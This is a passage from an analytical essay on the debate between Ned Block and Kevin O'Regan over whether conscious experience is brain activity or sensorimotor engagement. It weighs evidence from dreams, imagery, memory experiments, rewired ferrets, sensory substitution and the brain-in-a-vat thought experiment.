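Block's other two experiments compared conscious with unconscious perception. In a typical version of Larry Jacoby's exclusion task, the experimenter flashes a word, then shows its first few letters and asks for any completion except that word. People who saw the word consciously use it less often than a baseline group does, while people who saw it only unconsciously use it more often. In the face experiment, Vincent de Gardelle and colleagues (2011) blended pictures of two people in varying proportions and showed the blends before a quick decision, such as whether a face was famous or whether it was American or French. The effect of unconsciously seen faces varied by degrees with the blend, while consciously seen faces had the effect of one person or the other. Block thought the brain represented the faces in two formats, and that the differences in behaviour resulted from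 the formats.

O'Regan answered that these experiments concern the kind of cognitive access people have, which is separate from sensory quality. This is consistent with his theory but hard to reconcile with his answer about grip, where he counted a law because it affected behaviour. In the exclusion task, the same flashed word has opposite effects on behaviour depending on whether people consciously saw it, yet he says the difference is irrelevant to quality. He could say that only regularities linking movement to input count, since the word would shift across the retina in the same way whether or not anyone consciously saw it. But then he would need a separate reason for including accurate grip, which is something people do with the input.

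### Tuned brains and tricked brains

In his fifth post, Block complained that "tuned" was only a metaphor. O'Regan responded by returning to the example of the sponge, in which the brain detects a law and the person has access to the category "soft". He added that a person who isn't touching a sponge can still have the feel of softness if something tricks either the detection or the access.

Electrical stimulation, or activity arising within the brain, might put the brain into a state like the one it is in during real squeezing, so that it detects a law that does not apply. O'Regan suggested that this happens in hallucinations, strong mental imagery and some dreams. The illusion can be partial. If the brain fails to register grabbiness, for example, the person knows that the experience is not of the real world, however similar it seems. He had earlier treated weak imagery differently, saying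 that a person who merely calls up associations with red registers none of its laws and has an experience closer to thinking.

Alternatively, the person's access might go wrong, so that they take their brain to be tuned to softness when it is not. O'Regan thought this could happen in dreams, when standards of evidence are low, and perhaps in some imagery. Such errors would allow for images without activity in the usual perceptual and motor areas.

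False detection is a reasonable idea, and less metaphorical than Block claimed. A smoke alarm set off by steam is still a smoke alarm because of its design and normal use. Similarly, a brain state could count as registering the law of softness because the person acquired it by squeezing soft things. But O'Regan insisted that his "detection" involved no representation, and it is hard to see how a brain can be wrong about which law applies unless it represents the law in at least a minimal sense. He and Noë had readily granted in 2001 that the brain must represent sensorimotor laws.

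False access is a worse problem. If the laws to which the brain is tuned determine the quality of an experience, then a dreamer whose brain is not tuned to softness does not feel softness, and only believes that they do. Yet O'Regan offered false access as a way of *having* the feel. This means a cognitive error can produce the quality, which is the shift from ACTIVITY to COGNIZING that Block had objected to in his first post.

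O'Regan also gave conflicting accounts of what the feeling consists of. In his fourth reply he dismissed Block's objection about dreams by saying that "the sensorimotor theory is not an activity theory". In his fifth he wrote that "the phenomenality itself resides in the actual doing". Perhaps he meant that actual squeezing defines what softness is, and that other cases count because they resemble it. But he also held that someone who imagined a sponge vividly enough would be experiencing softness, even though that person isn't squeezing anything. So either the feeling can occur without the doing, or people who are dreaming or imagining don't have it.

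*A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) bears on O'Regan's idea that the trick can be partial. People had their brains scanned while they looked for a faint pattern in visual noise and imagined a pattern. Imagining and seeing both contributed to activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain, and people tended to judge that the pattern was really there when that activity was strong. This supports O'Regan's view that imagery can shade into apparent perception. However, the study linked the judgement to the strength of visual activity, and its results did not show that registering bodiliness or grabbiness made the difference.

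### One law for red

Block repeatedly made the same demand of O'Regan. In its fullest version, he asked O'Regan to "name a single genuine sensorimotor law" shared by the experiences of seeing, voluntarily imagining and dreaming of something red. The law must not also hold for green, and it must help explain why the three experiences can be alike. Block later said he would accept a temporary tendency to act instead of a law.

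O'Regan never named such a law. He called his colour model a promising start and returned to the example of softness, where the law is easy to state. He also appealed to similar brain states in the three cases, which Block took as conceding the argument. Block accused him of giving a disjunctive answer, in which an experience of red involves either obeying a law or having the brain state that normally goes with obeying it. He compared this to defining water as anything that either comes out of taps or has the same underlying structure as what comes out of taps. The second half of that definition shows that the structure is what matters.

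O'Regan denied that his answer was disjunctive. In all three cases, he said, the quality is the law that the brain has registered as applying. That law does apply when someone is seeing, but not when they are dreaming. He also rejected the comparison with water, because he thinks experience is a capacity, not a substance. An animal, for instance, is a predator because of what it does, not what it is made of.

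This is a legitimate reply. It means that the law of red only has to be registered in a dream, not to *hold* there, so the theory does not need a law that all three experiences obey. But O'Regan still had to tell Block what the law was. One candidate, from his colour model, is the matrix that describes how a red surface changes light. He would then have to show that the brain registers something like this matrix when a person dreams of red or pictures it. He offered no evidence of that, so he did not meet Block's challenge.

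Block gave a reason to doubt that such evidence exists. He asked readers to picture a capital D, rotate it 90° anticlockwise, and place it on top of a capital J. The result looks like an umbrella. He then asked whether the image included the direction of the light, or what would happen if they moved their heads. His own images were too abstract for such questions to apply. If an image of something red can be equally abstract, it contains nothing about how red surfaces behave when the light changes. The exercise is suggestive, but it involves shape rather than colour and relies on what people notice about their own images. O'Regan could also class the umbrella as weak imagery, though he would then have to explain why it seems to have a shape that people can discover by looking.

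Dreams may be closer to seeing than Block allowed. In 2018, LaBerge, Benjamin Baird and Philip Zimbardo studied lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming and can carry out instructions agreed beforehand. The dreamers moved a thumb slowly in front of them and followed it with their eyes while awake, in imagination and during REM sleep. Their eyes followed the dreamed thumb smoothly, much as they followed the real one, but followed the imagined one in jumps. So at least one link between eye movement and visual experience holds in dreams, and not all dreams are as kaleidoscopic as Block's.

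This helps O'Regan with dreams but makes the challenge harder, because imagining differs here from both seeing and dreaming. The link also concerns motion, so it would be the same for a red thumb and a green one. The sleepers' eyes were closed, so the smooth movements matched what they dreamed, not any change in the light reaching their eyes. A defender of the sensorimotor theory can say that the brain was applying a law of seeing without the usual input, while Block can say that the brain produced the dreamed thumb and the eyes followed.

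## Whether experience depends on the brain alone

Block's explanation of the dreamed thumb draws on a view he defended in his 2005 review of Noë's book, where he asked what the smallest physical basis of an experience is. When someone sees a ripe tomato, factors such as the tomato, the light, the moving eyes and the activity in the brain together guarantee the experience. Any factor that could be missing without changing the experience is at most a cause of it, and whatever remains is part of what the experience is. Block thought only brain activity would remain. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, quote him as writing that if the relevant brain state came about "somehow", the experience would occur too.

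Noë argued that a creature needs a body like ours to perceive as we do, because only such a body can have our perceptual skills. Block replied that the body and its skills help cause the brain state but are not part of the experience. Gangopadhyay and Kiverstein (2008), in *Enactivism and the Unity of Perception and Action*, consider the sensorimotor theory especially vulnerable to this objection. They also criticise O'Regan and Noë for separating sensorimotor behaviour from cognition. O'Regan and Noë hold that a missile guidance system can be sensitive to its surroundings without being aware of them. But if a system can use sensorimotor laws without experiencing anything, using them seems more like one contribution to experience than the experience itself.

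### Experience without access

Block thinks that only some of the brain's active parts belong to the basis of an experience. In his 2007 paper *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, he discussed the fusiform face area. When experimenters show a face to one eye and a house to the other, people see the face and the house alternately, each for a few seconds. Activity in the area rises when they see the face and falls when they see the house, although the pictures stay the same. Block called the area a candidate for the "core" neural basis of seeing a face, meaning the part that distinguishes this experience from others. Nobody supposes that activity in this area would be enough for the experience by itself. The "total" basis, which is enough, also includes whatever makes a person conscious at all, perhaps the connections between the cortex, the thalamus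 and the upper brainstem.

It is harder to say whether the total basis includes the machinery of cognitive access. A brain-damaged patient known as G.K. could identify a single object on either side, but when shown objects on both sides, he denied seeing the one on the left. When the object on the left was a face, his fusiform face area was almost as active as when he reported seeing it. Either G.K. had an experience he did not know about, or the activity was not enough for experience. Asking him can't settle which, because he would deny seeing the face in both cases.

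Block tried to get around this problem with evidence from memory experiments. In 1960 George Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. They felt they had seen all the letters, yet could name only three or four. But when a signal just after the letters vanished indicated one row, they could name three or four letters from whichever row it was. Since they did not know in advance which row they would need, they must have kept information about at least nine of the twelve letters. In later experiments, the teams of Landman and Sligte showed people rectangles or bars and asked whether a particular one had changed orientation. In one of the Sligte team's tests, people retained nearly eight of sixteen bars when the cue came a second after the display had gone. Block concluded that people experience more than the access system can hold, so the two systems must be at least partly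 separate.

In *Phenomenal consciousness lite* (2007), O'Regan and Myin objected that the stored information might not be experienced at all. It might only be available for a short time, and people might feel they have seen everything because they can retrieve any part of it. The longer storage in the newer experiments shows that the information is in the cortex, but O'Regan and Myin accused Block of simply assuming that this kind of cortical processing is experience. They also complained that he had watered down his originally sharp distinction between experience and access. His evidence now consisted of what people could report, so his "phenomenal consciousness" looked to them like a weaker form of access.

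Block answered that he had other reasons for thinking that people experienced the details before the cue:

- They often say that they read their answers off an impression that was there all along.
- They had half a second or more to look at the display in most of these experiments, which is plenty of time to see it in detail.
- Nobody reports a vague impression becoming detailed when the cue appears.
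- The information persists at all levels of the visual system, including those that deal with depth and motion.

Block admitted assuming that consciousness has a neural signature, but only in humans and other mammals with similar senses. He thought most researchers assumed the same. He denied ever concluding that experience has no effects. If experience has effects, reports can be evidence of it without being part of it.

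So Block did not infer experience merely from activity in the cortex. But O'Regan and Myin can explain the first and third of his reasons equally well. If each letter becomes available as soon as a person looks for it, all the letters will seem to have been there throughout, just as a refrigerator light seems to be always on because it is on whenever anyone checks. In another commentary on the paper, Prinz took a position between the two. He agreed with Block that people experience more than they have taken into working memory, but thought they experience only what attention has made available to working memory. The experiments fit this view too, because people were attending to the whole display.

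Researchers still disagree about which parts of the brain matter for consciousness. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a large test of two leading theories in *Nature*. One theory places the basis of consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex. The other holds that consciousness depends on the brain broadcasting information widely, with an important role for the frontal lobes. The results contradicted central predictions of both. A clear win for either theory would not have settled Block's dispute with O'Regan, because O'Regan expects every experience to involve brain activity of some kind and denies only that the activity *is* the experience.

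### Hallucinations, ferrets and rubber hands

In 2012, Block added evidence from brain damage. Some patients who have lost the primary visual cortex, where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, still have intense visual hallucinations. Damage to the frontal lobes, including the classic motor areas, does not abolish the perception of colour, shape or motion. Block concluded that basic visual experience can survive the loss of much of the brain's machinery for input and movement. He allowed that areas of the parietal lobe that plan reaching might be essential, a possible exception that O'Regan did not take up.

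Visual hallucinations in patients with brain damage make it hard to argue that seeing requires signals to arrive from the eyes in the usual way. But they don't show that experience is independent of sensorimotor laws, because the patients may have learned those laws before the damage and may retain them in undamaged parts of the brain.

O'Regan objects that finding the brain areas involved in experience leaves the explanatory gap open. He and Noë had applied this objection to neurons that respond when a person seems to see a contour that isn't there. They thought that connecting such a neuron to others would not close the gap, because complex or synchronised firing is still only firing. In their view, the neurons supply information that the animal uses when it acts. O'Regan compares the brain's role in experience to the role of organs in life. A heartbeat helps keep an animal alive, but no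 one thinks it generates a separate thing called life.

O'Regan also claimed that his approach makes sense of several findings that scientists usually attribute to the brain's ability to reorganise itself. In one, surgeons altered the brains of young ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex, and the ferrets came to see with it. O'Regan thought the cortex changed because the brain had learned the laws of vision, and that these changes did not cause the new experience.

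The ferrets are good evidence against the old idea that activity in a given place in the cortex always produces the same kind of experience. But Block can say that the auditory cortex came to support vision because the new signals changed its organisation and responses. This would fit his view that experience depends on brain activity, since that activity had changed. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the ferrets acquired new sensorimotor laws and new brain activity together.

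Sensory substitution raises a similar problem. In one device, a camera controls a grid of vibrating points on a blind person's skin, and with practice the user can identify objects at a distance. O'Regan and Noë called this a kind of vision when described coarsely, though not the same as ordinary sight, because moving the camera changes the pattern of vibration in some of the ways that moving the eyes changes the image on the retina. Block disputed this kind of interpretation in "Spatial Perception via Tactile Sensation", a 2003 reply to Noë and the philosopher Susan Hurley. As the title suggests, a user might learn where things are through sensations that are still tactile. Similarly, drivers can feel the kerb through the wheels of a car, an example that O'Regan uses to support his own view. The driver attends to the kerb, but the feel is still one of touch. Identifying distant objects is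 therefore not enough to show that the user's experience has become visual.

O'Regan's third example is the rubber hand illusion. An experimenter hides a person's real hand, puts a rubber one in view, and strokes both with brushes at the same time. Many people begin to feel the touch on the rubber hand. This shows that the felt location of a touch depends on how sight and touch vary together. The illusion provides little support for the idea that a person's own movements are part of the experience, since the person sits still throughout. Block can treat the matching strokes as the cause of a change in the brain.

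### Water or life

All this evidence leaves open whether brain activity is the experience or only makes it possible. O'Regan and Block came closer to addressing this directly in their 2012 exchange. In his first reply, O'Regan explained hallucinations and strong mental images by saying that the brain is active in much the same way as in normal seeing, so the person has a similar experience. Block replied "OF COURSE!", saying that this was his own theory and that he could not see how it could also be a sensorimotor one. He thought colour areas such as V4 and V8 were probably the basis of the experience itself, and he warned O'Regan that stretching the word "input" to cover activity there would be "disguised capitulation".

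O'Regan answered that brain activity plays a different role in the two theories. Block holds that activity in V4 and V8 underlies the experience of red, whereas O'Regan holds that it helps a person to engage with things in a way that obeys the laws of red. On O'Regan's account, if forming a mental image activates the same mechanisms, the person has the impression of engaging with something red, and therefore experiences red. But this argument depends heavily on what "impression" means. If the impression is itself an experience, O'Regan has not explained it. If it is only a judgement or a brain state, he has to explain why having it is enough for an experience when no engagement is taking place.

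Block then called O'Regan's answer disjunctive and compared it to a bad definition of water, an example he took from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Water could exist in a universe without taps, and a different liquid, which Putnam called XYZ, could come out of taps and fall from the sky. All water is H2O, and Block thinks that experiences of red likewise share an underlying nature, for which the only plausible candidate is a state of the brain.

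O'Regan compared experience to life. He argued that we can imagine living things made of different materials, so no substance is common to everything alive. In his view, the "superficial" answer to what living things have in common, in terms of what they can do, is the right one. He accused Block of treating experience as a thing, much as vitalists had searched for a vital spirit. Block said he was happy to "reify" experience if that only meant believing that experiences of red have something substantive in common that science should explain.

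Neither comparison settles the matter, because O'Regan and Block each assume what they need to show. Biologists can recognise life in unfamiliar materials because they broadly agree on what living things do, but O'Regan and Block disagree about whether experience is something an organism does. Chemists had good evidence that water has a single hidden structure, whereas the corresponding claim about red is what Block is arguing for.

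O'Regan overstated his case when he said that the brain of someone dreaming of red or imagining it is "in the same state" as when it is tuned to the sensorimotor law in real seeing. Block replied that early visual areas are known to behave differently in these cases, and that only the areas underlying conscious experience are active in the same way. O'Regan then claimed only a partial similarity, and said the experiences are alike because the brain states are tuned to the same laws, not because of the brain states themselves. This position is consistent, but it leaves brain activity as the only evidence that a dreamer's brain is tuned to anything.

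### A brain that came about by chance

In his last post, Block used an old thought experiment to try to find out what O'Regan was committed to. A brain floats in a vat of nutrients while a computer stimulates its nerves exactly as a body and its surroundings would. Some sensorimotor theorists, including Noë, had answered that the computer would in effect be the brain's body. Block therefore removed the computer and supposed that the same history of stimulation occurred by chance, however unlikely, in a brain that might never have belonged to a body. He asked whether this brain would experience red if its activity matched that of someone seeing red.

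O'Regan said that a brain in a vat would experience red if the vat gave it a perfect illusion of a real physical environment and the brain had fully encoded the person's past, including their having seen red things. He still denied that the brain state "is" the experience. Normally, he wrote, the brain state enables an interaction with the world, and this interaction is the experiencing of red. He called the brain in the vat a "pathological" case, along with dreams and hallucinations, in which a person believes they are really interacting with the world.

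The conditions protect less of the theory than they seem to. A brain that exactly matches a normal person's has whatever traces that person's past left, so it automatically meets the second condition. But the brain Block imagines may never have seen a tomato or moved an eye. Earlier in the exchange, O'Regan had said that people can experience softness by imagining it only if they have already learned the relevant laws. He now accepted that a brain could experience red without having learned anything, as long as chance had given it the right structure. He therefore can't appeal to how the brain acquired its state to explain what makes that state count as registering the laws of red.

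O'Regan and Noë had already made part of this concession in 2001, when they accepted that neural activity during a dream is enough to produce the dream. But the dreamer they had in mind had a body and had learned the sensorimotor laws by using it. By 2012 O'Regan no longer required the body or the learning, and Block drew the natural conclusion that "no body is even necessary".

O'Regan can still say that brain activity is sufficient for an experience without being identical to it. The distinction is real, but the brain in the vat raises the same difficulty as the vividly imagined sponge, because nobody is interacting with anything in either case. O'Regan might reply that "experience" covers both the normal case and cases that the brain can't distinguish from it. But then the state of the brain determines which cases belong to the second group.

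Thompson and Cosmelli had challenged the argument at a much earlier step. To work normally in a vat, they said, a brain would need a blood supply that responded from moment to moment to its neurons' demands, and a system for removing waste and controlling blood chemistry. To see normally, it would also need stimulation that changed with its own commands to move the eyes. They argued that the only practical way to provide this stimulation would be to give the brain sensory and motor equipment that it could control. Such a vat would in effect be a living body, so the experiment would not show that a brain can do without a body.

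This doesn't rule out Block's brain, which gets everything it needs by luck. Thompson and Cosmelli doubted that such a brain could last long enough to experience anything. Even if it could, they saw no reason to think it would. A stomach outside a body might go through all the internal states of a normal stomach, they wrote, but it would not be digesting, because the body and its surroundings would be missing. In their view, a brain by itself would likewise not be experiencing anything.

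The comparison with digestion is persuasive only to someone who already thinks that experience is a process extending beyond a single organ. Block thinks experience is more like a fever, which a patient has regardless of its cause. Thompson and Cosmelli's more substantial point is that a purely neural explanation may be the wrong one to look for, even if a person's experience never changes without a change in their brain, because brain and body may be too closely coupled for scientists to vary one while holding the other fixed. This is a criticism of Block's research programme more than of his claim that the brain is the smallest basis sufficient for experience.

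In *Spreading the Joy?*, Clark, whose ping-pong robot had troubled O'Regan and Noë, found flaws in several arguments for extending the basis of consciousness beyond the head. He also argued that experience may depend on neurons firing together to within thousandths of a second, and that the rest of the body is too slow to contribute to this. Thompson and Cosmelli replied that his argument would show only that fast brain activity is necessary for experience, not that it is enough. O'Regan can't fully use their defence, because he had agreed that the brain in the vat would experience red.

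### Closing the explanatory gap

Despite these difficulties, O'Regan offers an explanation of why experience is as it is. He and Noë divided the explanatory gap into three questions: why a thing looks one way rather than another, why one experience is visual and another tactile, and why there is any experience at all. They answered the first two by pointing to differences in sensorimotor laws. For the third, they listed what people seem to mean when they say there is something it is like to see, and tried to explain each item.

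On their account, bodiliness and grabbiness explain both why an experience forces itself on a person and why it seems to continue without a break. The person understands that moving would change the input and that any sudden change would seize their attention, and they find something there whenever they look. No process in the brain has to continue along with the experience. If that is right, some of the processes that neuroscientists are looking for may not exist. O'Regan and Noë gave a different explanation for why people find it impossible to put experiences fully into words. The sensorimotor laws connect commands in thousands of motor nerves with signals in thousands of sensory ones, and the brain can use these laws without the person being able to describe them.

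These explanations concern what people say about experience, and they are more specific than anything Block provides. They answer the third question only for someone who agrees that explaining every item on the list leaves nothing else to explain, and Block does not agree with that.

In 2012 O'Regan explained the theory's advantage in terms of language. The words we use for ways of interacting are close to the words we use for experiences, so it is easy to see why being able to squish something should go with feeling softness. A description of neurons has no such connection with softness, so a neuroscientist has to add an arbitrary rule linking the two. O'Regan admitted that the connection was harder to make for red, but was willing to bet that it could be made.

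Block thought the example of softness made O'Regan's bet look better than it was, because the word's meaning trivially includes a link with pressing. He argued that feeling hot, being in pain and seeing red require no activity, so red remains a problem for O'Regan. He added that his own theory accounts for softness just as well, because the brain of someone who dreams of squeezing a sponge can represent the squeezing.

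Block had no explanation of his own. He borrowed a comparison from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagined telling a Greek thinker from before Socrates' time that matter is energy. The statement would be true, but the thinker would lack the concepts to understand how it could be. Block thought we likewise lack the concepts to understand how experience and the brain could be the same, even though we can have evidence that they are. He expected the missing concepts to come from neuroscience rather than from "sensorimotor science".

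O'Regan is right that this leaves the gap open, but his answer about the vat reopens it in his own theory. Describing experience in terms of squeezing and looking may suit someone who does those things, but the brain in the vat does neither, and O'Regan agrees that it experiences red. It shares with a normal perceiver a brain state tuned to a law. Block's last question was why being tuned to a law should feel like anything, and O'Regan replied by returning to his example of softness.
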